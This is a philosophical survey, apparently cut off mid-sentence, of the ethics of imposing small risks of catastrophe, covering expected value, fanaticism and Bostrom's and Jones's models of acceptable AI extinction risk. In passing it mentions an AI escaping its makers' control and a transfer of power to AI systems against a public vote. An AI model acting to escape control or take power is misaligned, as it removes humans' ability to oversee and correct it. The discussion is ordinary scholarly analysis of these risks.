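# Moral responsibility for technologies with a small chance of catastrophe

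## The moral question and the terms it needs

The ethics of risk is the branch of moral philosophy that asks when people may expose others to a chance of harm. One of its topics is the moral responsibility of those who build, fund, approve or permit a technology that will probably do good but has a small chance of killing a very large number of people, possibly everyone. Physicists, biologists and the heads of artificial intelligence companies have all faced decisions about such technologies.

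Philosophers came to the subject late. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) describes an old division of labour in which moral philosophers judged acts whose results were known and left chance to decision theory, the study of how to choose well given one's values and the available probabilities. This division works badly. Suppose one person throws a brick from a high building at somebody below, and another drops a brick from the same building without checking whether anyone is there. The two acts differ morally, but the difference is hard to find in a calculation of probabilities. People who run dangerous technologies are not trying to hurt anyone, so their case is closer to the dropped brick, though many of them do check for danger first, sometimes with great care.

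### The test run

In a simplified case, a laboratory director is deciding whether to start a test run of a new machine. The run has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people in the world. If nothing goes wrong, it will save 10,000 people who would otherwise die. These people are a random draw from the world's population, so nobody can know beforehand who they will be. The moral question is whether the director may start the run.

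The numbers are fixed, but other morally relevant details are still open: whether anyone outside the laboratory has agreed to the run, whether the director stands to profit, and whether a year's delay would allow a safer machine. Besides probability and severity, the encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* lists who exposes whom to the risk, with what intentions, how much the exposed people know, and whether they consented.

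A probability is a number between 0, for what cannot happen, and 1, for what is certain. Philosophers disagree about what the number measures. Placani and Broadhead set out the two main readings in *Risk, Responsibility, and Their Relations*: a probability is either a frequency, such as the share of men over 60 who have diabetes, or somebody's degree of confidence. The frequency reading fits the test run poorly, because nobody has started the machine a million times and recorded the results. The director's figure is more likely to be an expert estimate. An engineer might reach it by noting that two safeguards each fail once in a thousand runs and multiplying the two chances. But the multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, meaning that one safeguard's failure does not change the chance that the other fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of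 three safety valves in one factory hall, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of failure. The chance that all three fail is higher than one in a billion, because a single fire could destroy them all. The test run example assumes that one in a million is the correct figure, although real decision-makers seldom have such certainty.

The expected value of an act is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all the outcomes. Counting only the deaths that the run might cause gives the expected deaths:

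8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000

The same calculation for the people saved gives 10,000 × 999,999/1,000,000, or just under 10,000. So on average, the run saves about 2,000 more people than it kills. Many risk analysts call the product of probability and severity "the risk", a usage that entered the field with a 1975 American study of reactor safety. It is clearer to use "risk" only for the chance of something bad, and to use a separate term for the product.

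The figure of 8,000 deaths is an average, since the test run would kill either everybody or nobody. If a million planets like this one each ran the test once, about one of them would lose its whole population, which comes to 8,000 deaths per planet.

Each person has a 1-in-1,000,000 chance of dying in the accident and roughly a 1-in-800,000 chance of being among those saved, so everyone's prospects improve slightly. How much that improvement matters depends on whether one judges the act *ex ante*, by each person's prospects before the outcome is known, or *ex post*, by what people actually suffer afterwards.

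### Risks that come to nothing

*Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022) defines risk imposition as creating or raising the likelihood of something bad happening to someone else. On that definition, the risk has been imposed as soon as the machine starts, even though harm probably won't follow. The philosopher Judith Thomson called a risk that never turns into harm a "pure risk", though strictly the term should cover only risks that lead to no injury, fear or other loss.

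The standard illustration of pure risk is a man who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping friend. The gun does not fire and the friend never finds out. Maheshwari and Nyholm also count the risk that trials of self-driving cars posed to residents of Chandler, Arizona, who protested against them in 2018. None of the protesters was physically harmed, but they were afraid, and one had seen a car nearly hit his 10-year-old son, so the sleeping friend is the clearer case. The residents objected that nobody had asked them, and that objection holds whether or not a car ever hits anyone.

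An act can seem wrong even if it hurts no one. Suppose a bridge has a 50 percent chance of collapsing under one very heavy transport. The engineer decides not to reinforce it, and it holds. If the actual outcome alone determines whether the decision was right, the engineer decided rightly, which is hard to believe. *Risk Ethics* adds the practical objection that a standard that depends on the outcome gives no guidance to a person who has to act before the outcome occurs. That objection seems decisive for the director, whatever role outcomes may have in judging people afterwards.

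The point applies more strongly to the test run than to driving or medicine. The run has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, and otherwise it harms no one. If only actual harm could make the run wrong, no living person would ever have grounds to object to it. Whether the run is wrong therefore depends almost entirely on the morality of pure risk.

This does not make every imposition of risk wrong. *Risk Ethics* contrasts driving with a 1-in-10 chance of running over a pedestrian, which is wrong by common intuition, with driving with a 1-in-1-billion chance, which has to be permissible if anyone is to drive at all. The director's one-in-a-million risk to each individual lies between the two, but the director imposes it on 8 billion people at once.

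### Dying separately and dying together

A fire on a train at Kaprun in Austria killed 155 people, and the regional governor called it a catastrophe. In *Catastrophic Risk*, Stefánsson compares the fire with the 552 deaths on Austrian roads in a single year, which happened one or a few at a time and which few people would call a catastrophe.

The test run has a similar counterpart. Instead of risking a single great accident, the machine gives off a substance that exposes each of the 8 billion people to an independent one-in-a-million chance of a fatal reaction. It saves the same 10,000 people.

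| | Test run | Separate deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's chance of being killed | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Expected deaths | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Likely number of deaths | 0 | between 7,700 and 8,300 |
| Chance that nobody is killed | 999,999 in a million | practically none |
| Chance that everyone is killed | 1 in a million | practically none |

The decision analyst Ralph Keeney proposed that, of two risks with the same expected deaths, the one with the larger possible toll and the smaller probability is more catastrophic. A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths is thus more catastrophic than one certain death. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, extend the idea to any two distributions of deaths with the same average, calling the more spread-out one more catastrophic. By that measure, the test run is far more catastrophic than its counterpart.

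Whether it is also worse is a separate question. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and can choose among four planes, one of which is defective, though nobody knows which. Each member has a 1-in-4 chance of dying however they split up. If they take separate planes, one of them is certain to die and the other three will grieve. If they fly together, there is a 3-in-4 chance that nobody dies and almost no chance of bereavement. Schelling thought they should fly together. Stefánsson gives an example that suggests the opposite. Ann and Bob are the only two doctors in a remote village that could hardly attract new ones. A policy that kills exactly one of them has the same expected deaths as a policy with an even chance of killing both or neither, but only the second could leave the village without a doctor.

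These cases suggest that how bad it is for people to die together depends on how their deaths affect those who remain. If the test run killed everyone, there would be no one to grieve, as in Schelling's family, but also no one to recover. Mogensen (2023) observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity survives. The key difference seems to be that others will outlive them. If the loss of those others, and of everyone who might have come after, is a further harm, a count of 8,000 expected deaths leaves it out.

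### Four questions about responsibility

"Is the director responsible?" can mean at least four things, and the answers can differ. Someone who asks it may want to know whether starting the run is wrong, whether the director is to blame, who has a duty to prevent the harm, or who must pay for it.

An agent with an excuse can act wrongly without being to blame. *What is an excuse* (2018) treats wrongness and blame as separate judgments with separate criteria. Suppose that the laboratory's engineers have forged the safety report, and the director reasonably believes that the machine cannot hurt anyone. The run still exposes everybody to the same danger. If exposing people to that danger is wrong, it is arguably still wrong here, but it would be unfair to blame the director. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes blame as a response that may follow the judgment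 that a person is morally responsible for bad or wrong behaviour. According to Placani and Broadhead, most accounts of blame require that the person did something wrong, has the ordinary capacities of a moral agent, has some causal connection to what happened, and acted with knowledge and control. Philosophers dispute the exact content of each condition and whether all of them are necessary.

The duty to prevent is a forward-looking responsibility, a duty to see that something is done or does not happen. It often comes with a role. A supermarket's night manager has to see that the shelves are full by morning, and may have to answer for empty shelves even when a careless clerk dropped the pallets. Similarly, a safety inspector who never touched the machine may have a duty to stop the run.

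Backward-looking responsibility concerns what somebody has already done. It includes blame, punishment and the duty to compensate. Someone can owe compensation without being to blame. The law sometimes makes a blameless employer pay for an employee's wrongdoing, for example. If the machine caused separate deaths, some 8,000 families might have a claim against the laboratory, even if everyone there had behaved impeccably.

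This part of morality hardly applies to the test run itself. If the run is uneventful, there is no loss to compensate, and people can be blamed only for imposing a risk that came to nothing. If the accident happens, nobody is left to pay compensation or receive it. Prevention is therefore the main concern. When a catastrophe leaves survivors, they can seek both punishment and compensation, provided those at fault are still alive and able to pay.

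### Recklessness and negligence

Arguments about dangerous technology often use two words for fault, recklessness and negligence. Recklessness is knowingly taking an unjustified risk. Negligence is failing to take the care that a reasonable person would take. In *Negligence*, Amaya distinguishes them with variations on one story. Annie cooks lunch for a friend who has warned her about his peanut allergy, and she fries the chicken in peanut oil. If she remembers the allergy but uses the oil anyway because lunch is late, she is reckless. If she forgets the allergy, she is negligent. If her roommate has refilled the olive oil bottle with peanut oil and she has no reason to suspect it, the friend's reaction is an accident for which she is not at fault.

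On the usual view, awareness of the risk distinguishes recklessness from negligence, and recklessness is the worse fault, other things being equal. Greenberg (2023) defends this view in *Awareness and the Recklessness/Negligence Distinction*. He treats awareness as a standing state, like knowledge, which need not be a conscious thought. A director who read the safety report last month is still aware of the danger while thinking about something else at the controls.

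The legal philosopher Antony Duff draws the line between negligence and recklessness differently. He holds that a reckless person accepts the risk as worth taking, and that failing to notice a danger can sometimes show that acceptance. A director who never asks whether the machine could kill anyone, because the answer would make no difference, is negligent on the usual view but may well be reckless on Duff's. Greenberg replies that nobody can accept a risk without being aware of it, since accepting a risk is a way of responding to the fact that it exists. This is persuasive about the word "accept", but less persuasive as a reason to think the indifferent director is any better than one who read about the danger and went ahead with misgivings.

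The words "knowingly" and "reckless" cannot settle whether the test run is wrong. A director who knows the figures and starts the machine has knowingly taken a risk, but has been reckless only if the risk was unjustified. Whether it was unjustified is the point in dispute, so calling the director reckless at the outset assumes the answer.

### Evidence on a moral question

Arguments can show what a principle commits its holder to, while records of real decisions show what people knew at the time and who could have stopped them. The law shows which duties a society has chosen to enforce, and surveys and experiments show what people judge acceptable and which details influence them. But Rheinberger and Treich rightly separate how people behave in the face of catastrophe from how they should behave. Even if nine people in ten would let the director start the machine, they could be wrong.

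## Arguments from expected value

On an expected-value view, the right act is the available act with the highest expected value. Utilitarians, who judge acts by the total well-being they produce, usually handle uncertainty this way, and economists do something similar when they weigh the costs and benefits of a policy. The view suits a director who has to decide, because it gives a definite answer once the probabilities and values have been estimated. The calculation also includes the people who will die if the machine stays off, who are easy to forget in a discussion of accidents.

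### Two verdicts on the test run

If only people now alive count, and all their deaths are equally bad, the director may start the machine, because in expectation it would save just under 10,000 lives and cause 8,000 deaths. A strict version of this view requires the director to start it. But the margin is small. The two totals would be equal at a risk of 1 in 800,000, and starting the machine would be wrong at any higher risk.

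The answer also depends on what else the director could do. Suppose that waiting a year would halve the risk, but 1,000 of the 10,000 people would die in the meantime. Waiting would save 9,000 people and cause 4,000 expected deaths, a net gain of 5,000 lives, compared with 2,000 from starting now. Starting now would then be wrong, even though it is better than never starting.

Future people change the result far more. In 2013, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, made a deliberately conservative estimate of how many there could be. He supposed that the Earth will stay habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. If each of them lives for about a century, there could be 10^16 future lives, or ten million billion. An accident that killed everyone would prevent all of them, so the expected loss from the test run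 is:

10,000,000,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10,000,000,000

Running the machine would cause 10 billion expected deaths, if preventing a life counts the same as ending one, and would save 10,000 people. The director is therefore not permitted to start it. On these figures, the run would be permissible only if the risk fell below about one in a trillion.

### Small chances and large numbers

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, lists ignoring a chance because it is very small, such as one in a million, as one of five mistakes in moral mathematics. He grants that a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person may not deserve any attention. But a nuclear engineer who faces the same chance of killing a million people ought to think about it, and most people would agree. The expected number of deaths is one millionth in the first case and one in the second, so the large number of people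 affected roughly cancels out the small chance.

Parfit's other reason is that small risks add up when they are repeated. Suppose that each of the many components in a reactor has a one-in-a-million daily chance of failing in a way that causes a catastrophe. Designers who ignored chances that small would ignore the risk from every component. With 100 reactors and 1,000 such components in each, there would be a million such risks in ten days, and the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time would be about 63 percent.

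Both reasons apply to the director. The run endangers 8 billion people, and other laboratories may have similar machines. If a thousand laboratories each made one run a week and dismissed the risk as negligible, humanity would face roughly a 5 percent chance of extinction every year. Parfit argues that people should add up such small risks. His argument works well against a cut-off at one in a million, although philosophers still dispute whether some far smaller chances may be ignored.

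### The weight of future generations

Parfit also asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he believed the difference between the two wars is very much greater, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and could last for another billion years. Bostrom quotes this passage and calculates that, if 10^16 lives are at stake, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point is worth as much as saving 100 million people.

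These figures rest on Bostrom's stated assumption that the value of a life does not depend on whether the person already exists. Many philosophers reject it. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes "equivalence" views, on which extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths involved in going extinct, from "further-loss" views, on which the absence of later generations can be bad as well. Jan Narveson, who holds an equivalence view, saw nothing bad in everyone freely deciding to have no children, even if humanity died out. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, by contrast, called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

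On Narveson's side of this dispute, the expected loss from the test run stays at 8,000 deaths. An equivalence view removes only the extra 10 billion from the calculation. The remaining 8,000 is still a great many deaths, and the view does not justify the director in treating them casually.

Someone who gives future people any real weight can condemn the run without a number as large as Bostrom's. The run's advantage is about 2,000 lives, so a one-in-a-million risk of losing 2 billion future lives is enough to cancel it. At a billion people per century, that is two centuries of human history. Alternatively, if all 10^16 lives are at stake, the risk cancels the advantage even if each future life counts for only a five-millionth as much as a present one.

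In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad starts from Bostrom's figure and argues that writers have inflated the value of reducing the risk of extinction. One reason to doubt the large estimates is that 10^16 is the number of people who could live if nothing else destroyed humanity first. If other causes created a 1-in-1,000 chance of extinction every century, humanity could expect to last about 1,000 centuries, which at a billion lives per century gives 10^12 future lives. The expected loss from the test run would then fall from 10 billion lives to a million. That makes a huge difference to how much people should spend on preventing extinction, but it would not justify the test run.

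If the example were changed so that the machine also produced knowledge that lowered the chance of extinction from other causes by two in a million, concern for future generations would become a reason to start it. Bostrom similarly argues that when an act saves a billion lives, its indirect effect on the risk of extinction, for better or worse, almost certainly matters more than the lives themselves. If the future counts in full, the 10,000 people whom the run would save therefore hardly affect whether the director should start the machine. The decision depends almost entirely on how the run would change humanity's chance of survival, which is probably what the director knows least about.

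### Bostrom's surgery analogy

More than a decade later, Bostrom took the opposite approach and left out future generations. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would benefit people now alive. Some critics have compared building it to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to risky surgery for severe heart disease, where the operation might kill the patient at once but the disease will eventually kill the patient without it. He notes that some 170,000 people die every day and that superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing.

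His simplest model compares an immediate launch with no launch ever. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left to live. If the launch succeeds, medicine holds everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old today, about 0.07 percent, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies immediately. Let *x* be the probability of failure. A launch raises life expectancy if

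(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97 percent. Even a 3 percent chance of 1,400 years is worth 42 years on average, slightly more than the 40 years that people would give up.

The general version allows life after the launch to be better as well as longer. Let *m*₀ and *m*₁ be the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching then raises expected quality-adjusted life if

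*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁)/(*q*₁ × *m*₀)

With yearly risks of 1/40 and 1/1,400 and no change in quality, the limit is again 97 percent. If life after the launch is twice as good, the limit rises to 98.6 percent. But if superintelligence adds only 20 years to the 40 that people can otherwise expect, it falls to 33 percent. The 97 percent figure therefore depends heavily on superintelligence almost eliminating ageing.

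A choice between launching now and never launching leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make the system safer. In Bostrom's next model, each year of waiting exposes people to the ordinary 1-in-40 risk of death, while safety work removes some fraction of the remaining risk from AI. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. If it starts at 50 percent, the best delay is 9.4 years. In both cases, the risk at launch is about 19 percent. Faster progress makes the launch much safer. If the risk starts at 50 percent and halves every year, the best delay is 3.9 years, by which time about 3 percent remains. If no progress is possible, then in the model, launching immediately is best at 95 percent risk and never launching is best at 99 percent.

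Other assumptions change these dates. If people care less about years in the distant future, long lives are worth less and waiting becomes more attractive. With a discount of 3 percent a year and no safety progress, a 50 percent risk is no longer worth taking. A better quality of life after launch generally favours launching sooner. So does giving priority to the worst off, since the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. Bostrom also expects safety work to go fastest just after the first capable system exists, when researchers can study it directly, so in many of his scenarios the best course is to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

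Bostrom says that he considers only existing people and that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he added that he would not endorse this restricted stance all things considered. He later explained that the simple model shows only that, given its assumptions, life expectancy would rise at any risk below 97 percent, not that a 97 percent risk is "acceptable".

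The model gives the same score to two very different gambles. A footnote in the paper allows *x* to stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. A launch that was certain to kill a random 96 percent of people and give the rest 1,400 years of life would therefore score the same as one with a 96 percent chance of killing everyone. Few people would approve of the first, and the second seems worse still to anyone who cares whether humanity survives. Bostrom answers this kind of objection by saying that going out to kill people may differ morally from letting a technology advance, even when the numbers match, and that very unequal outcomes may be bad in themselves. Both points are reasonable, but they rely on considerations that the model leaves out.

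### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström found Bostrom's paper alarming. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects first to its omission of future generations, which he finds especially odd because Bostrom did so much to draw attention to them. He calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause", because Bostrom can always disown the conclusions as mere results of an assumption. The charge seems too strong as a complaint about the method, since philosophers often work out what follows from a view they do not hold. It has more force against the paper's wording, because Bostrom claims that surgery is the right analogy without adding "if only existing people matter", and a hurried policymaker could easily miss that qualification where it appears elsewhere.

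Häggström also objects that Bostrom's models deal mainly in the length and quality of people's own lives, whereas many people also care about their descendants or about humanity's survival. He suspects that the average person, offered a chance of living to 1,000, would not accept even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. This is a guess about public opinion, but his point does not depend on the exact figure. If existing people care about the future, a calculation made on their behalf has to include that concern. Bostrom argues that the wish to protect grandchildren by waiting roughly balances the wish to save grandparents by hurrying, but this leaves out concern for people not yet born.

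Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, and proposes that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom has answered a similar criticism by saying that one can study the trade-offs of an operation without deciding who should have the final say. That is true, but it means that the calculation does not give a company the authority to go ahead.

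### Growth against extinction

Economists can estimate how much people value their own survival from how much they will pay, or give up in wages, to avoid ordinary risks. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses such estimates to ask how much risk of extinction would be worth taking for faster economic growth.

In the first model in Charles Jones's "The A.I. Dilemma: Growth versus Existential Risk," AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. A typical American consumes about $40,000 a year and values a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times as much. The expected loss from one more year of AI is therefore about 6 percent of consumption, which is less than the 10 percent gain. But as people grow richer, life becomes more valuable relative to further consumption. Once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption,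 the expected loss equals the gain, and under the model's assumptions it is optimal to stop using AI.

How long people should run the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. Economists often assume "log utility", which means that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. On that assumption, people should run the AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way. If the appeal of consumption fades faster, so that well-being has a ceiling, they should stop after about four and a half years, with consumption up by 57 percent and a total risk of 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, they should never start, even with log utility. Jones calls the two yearly risks "completely made up" and uses them to show how sensitive the answer is.

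A second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble at the start, as in the test run. In this model, AI also halves the ordinary death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Jones uses a number that economists call risk aversion to measure how fast the appeal of extra consumption fades. It is 1 for log utility and higher when the appeal fades faster.

| Model | What people gain if the gamble succeeds | Highest risk worth taking |
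|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | 1,400 years of life instead of 40 | 97% |
| Bostrom | 60 years of life instead of 40 | 33% |
| Jones, risk aversion just above 1 | 10% growth | 35% |
| Jones, risk aversion 2 | 10% growth | 4.9% |
| Jones, risk aversion 3 | 10% growth | 1.9% |
| Jones, risk aversion 2 | 10% growth and half the death rate | 29% |
| Jones, risk aversion 3 | 10% growth and half the death rate | 26.5% |

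The limits on acceptable risk run from about 2 percent to 97 percent, depending on what AI might provide and how much people would value it. None of them reflects evidence about how dangerous AI is. Wealth alone justifies little risk once risk aversion reaches 2. At that level, even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7 percent, and at a risk aversion of 3, only 2.6 percent. Longer life justifies much more risk, because lives saved from diseases such as cancer are the same kind of benefit as the lives that AI might end.

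In these models, giving more weight to the future does not always favour caution. When AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero, much as one would expect from Bostrom's 2013 argument. But when AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90 percent, because all later generations would also live longer.

Jones acknowledges two important gaps in his models. They treat a 10 percent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population, although many people think extinction is worse. They also leave out the option of delaying AI until it is safer. Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk*, adds a pause for safety work and allows for economic growth without advanced AI. Both additions give people a better alternative to taking the risk immediately, and Houlden finds that they weaken the case for accepting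 high risks.

Even a risk that is worth taking may be worth paying to reduce. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that American agencies value a life at about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's yearly output per head. This is an upper limit on worthwhile spending, since the spending may not reduce the risk by much. But in most of his scenarios it still makes sense to spend at least 1 percent of national output every year, and his central estimate is 15.8 percent. These figures give no weight to future generations. A developer who shows that a system's benefits outweigh its risks has therefore answered only part of the question, since a cheap precaution might make the same system safer.

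### Whose well-being counts

Expected-value arguments need a rule about whose lives count, and advanced AI makes that rule contentious. Writing about extinction in 2013, Bostrom used "humanity" to mean all intelligent life originating on Earth. If machines could be conscious and happy, a future full of them might, by his count, contain at least as much value as a future full of people.

*Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an essay in AI Frontiers by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, argues that this way of thinking is dangerous inside AI companies. Hendrycks criticises total utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise the sum of well-being across all conscious beings, with no preference for one's own species. He argues that if AI systems could feel more pleasure than humans from the same resources, a total utilitarian would have to favour giving them the resources, even at humanity's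 expense. He calls the influence of utilitarians at these companies an "insider threat". He does not think they necessarily want humans to die out, but he worries that some of them might accept a risk of it for the sake of a vast number of happy machines, for instance by handing power to AI systems after the public had voted to keep humans in control.

Hendrycks's evidence about the companies is weaker than his argument about the theory. It consists largely of personal and professional links between AI companies and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. He also cites a single researcher, Andrew Critch, who estimates that about 10 percent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior. His essay gives no example of a company accepting a risk of extinction for utilitarian reasons.

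Defenders of utilitarianism have replied that disliking a conclusion does not refute the principle behind it. Impartiality would also have required slave owners to free their slaves, and they would have disliked that too. The reply is fair philosophically. But Hendrycks also makes the political argument that a small group should not gamble with everyone's future on the basis of a moral theory that most people reject, and this could be right even if the theory were true.

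Another reply is that a utilitarian who would welcome happy machines still has strong reason to fear an AI that escapes its makers' control, because its goals might not include anyone's well-being. Utilitarians are therefore likely to support efforts to prevent such accidents. The reply is less reassuring about a deliberate transfer of power to machines that utilitarians believed to be happy and wise.

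### Who bears the risk and who chose it

Suppose now that the 10,000 people whom the test run will save are customers who have paid the laboratory for their places, rather than people drawn at random from the world's population. Everyone else faces a one-in-a-million chance of death and gets nothing in return. The expected numbers of deaths and lives saved are the same as before, so a calculation that counts only lives gives the same answer.

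The expected-value calculation would give the director the same answer whether the world's population had granted permission, refused it or never been asked, apart from any distress that a refusal and its aftermath might cause. A utilitarian can count that distress but not the refusal itself. Bostrom's heart patient weighs a risk to one life against a benefit to the same life and can decline the operation, whereas the director makes that choice for 8 billion people.

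## Whether very small probabilities can be ignored or trusted

On an expected-value view, every chance above zero counts, and even a minute one can decide what to do if the stakes are high enough. Kosonen (2025), in *Expected Value Fanaticism*, illustrates this with a choice between charities. One charity saves a single life for certain. A second has a 1 percent chance of saving 1,000 people, and a third has a 10^-26 chance of saving 10^27 people. The second and third each save 10 lives in expectation, so on this view the donor should prefer even the third to the first, although the third will almost certainly save nobody.

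Philosophers call this consequence "fanaticism". It holds that for any certain benefit and any probability above zero, however small, there is some larger benefit for which taking that probability would be better than taking the certain benefit. A parallel claim applies to harms.

If only people now alive count, the test run raises no such problem. It can kill at most 8 billion people, so a chance below 1 in 8 billion of killing everyone comes to less than one expected death. Counting future generations removes that limit. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, notes that under some of Bostrom's larger estimates of future lives, which include distant galaxies and digital minds, even a 10^-30 chance of extinction means trillions of expected deaths. Nobody could live by such calculations, because even crossing a street may have a greater than 10^-30 chance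 of setting off a global catastrophe. Häggström suspects that it does, since a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war.

Very small probabilities can also favour taking a risk. Suppose the director thinks there is a 10^-20 chance that the machine will one day make 10^40 happy lives possible. The expected gain is 10^20 lives, far more than the 10 billion expected deaths that counted against the run in Bostrom's conservative estimate.

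### Treating small probabilities as zero

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), the philosopher Bradley Monton proposes that decision-makers treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this idea in 1714. Its main difficulty is where to set the threshold, and Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, collects three proposals. The French naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, because reasonable people ignore that chance. His contemporary Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768 on similar grounds. Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion and allows that people may reasonably differ.

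Buffon's and Condorcet's standards both allow the director to ignore the one-in-a-million risk of an accident and start the machine, but Monton's requires the director to give that risk full weight. Buffon's reason is a poor one here because it concerns a man's attitude to his own death, whereas the director, like Parfit's nuclear engineer, would be risking other people's lives.

Moving the line does not remove the other objections. One is that whether a danger counts can depend on how finely somebody describes it. Suppose the line is at 1 in 10 million, and an accident could begin in any of 100 components, each with a 1-in-100-million chance of failing. A director who treats the accident as a single risk has to count it, but one who lists the 100 failures separately may ignore them all. Kosonen suggests treating outcomes of equal value as the same outcome, which would deal with this case.

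A harder problem arises when a risk unfolds in stages. Suppose an accident happens only if two independent safeguards fail, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance. A director who uses Condorcet's line ignores the one-in-a-million risk and sees no reason to pay for an emergency switch. But if the first safeguard fails, the risk rises to 1 in 1,000, and the same director would pay almost anything for the switch. Kosonen shows that such reversals can lead people who discount small probabilities to pay for things they could have had for free.

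Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that people who ignore a risk are indifferent to how small it is and how bad the outcome would be. A director who ignored the one-in-a-million risk would therefore have no reason to buy a ten-dollar valve that cut it to one in a billion.

Kosonen gives an example involving risk to other people, in which somebody fires into the air above a crowd in celebration, giving everyone a moment's excitement. Each person's chance of being hit is negligible, but the bullet will very probably hit someone. If each person's risk counts as zero, the shot improves everyone's prospects *ex ante*. The same problem arises in the version of the test run with separate deaths, where Buffon's threshold treats each person's risk as negligible even though the machine is practically certain to kill about 8,000 people. Theories of rights that disregard small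 risks face a similar difficulty.

### The devil's bargains

Rejecting fanaticism has a drawback even without a sharp line. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) describe a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth 10 years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth 100 years with probability 0.998. Each further exchange also multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by a tenth of a percent, so each looks like an excellent deal. After 50,000 exchanges, the person holds a ticket worth 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and dies that night.

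The general argument has four steps:

1. Start with any benefit that is certain.
2. Suppose that a large enough increase in a benefit can always make up for a slight fall in its probability. Then some larger, slightly less probable benefit is better than the first, another is better than the second, and so on.
3. A finite number of these steps brings the probability down to any level above zero.
4. Suppose also that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Then the last prospect is better than the first, and a minute chance of something enormous is better than a certainty.

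Every theory is therefore unattractive in one of three ways. On a "timid" theory, step 2 is false, because at some point no increase in the benefit can justify a slight extra risk. On a non-transitive theory, the principle in step 4 is false. Any other theory is fanatical. Beckstead and Thomas call such theories "reckless", but they don't mean the fault of recklessness.

The same argument works for deaths instead of years of life, and timidity then looks worse. Suppose the director ignores every chance below one in a million. One machine's chance of killing one person is just above that threshold, and another's chance of killing everybody is just below it. The director has to prefer the second machine. Beckstead and Thomas reject this kind of view as untenable, and it is hard to see how anyone responsible for a dangerous technology could defend it.

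Another timid approach sets an upper limit on how good or bad an outcome can be. On this approach, what happens far away can change what people should do here. If distant galaxies already contain so many happy lives that the universe's total value is close to the limit, rescuing hundreds of millions of people from poverty hardly matters.

Fanatical theories have trouble with the St Petersburg game. A coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with every toss: 2 units of value for heads on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third. Each possible result adds one unit to the expected value, so the total is infinite, although every actual prize is finite. Someone who values the game at its expected value would therefore exchange any prize they won for another chance to play. This makes the game better than every one of its possible results, which seems absurd.

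Kosonen considers the debate inconclusive. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel suggests treating formal decision theory as a tool that people may set aside when huge values make it fail. This seems reasonable for a chance of one in 10^21, but it would be a poor excuse for the director. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, estimates that commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, so airlines already work to keep risks below one in a million. Häggström gives serious weight to the 8,000 expected deaths from a one-in-a-million risk to everyone, but he will not condemn such a risk on that calculation alone. He thinks it comes too close to these paradoxes, though the comparison with aviation suggests that it does not.

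### Giving extra weight to the worst outcome

The philosopher Lara Buchak departs from expected value in another way. In her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, a cautious person may give bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would justify. For a gamble with two possible outcomes, the formula is:

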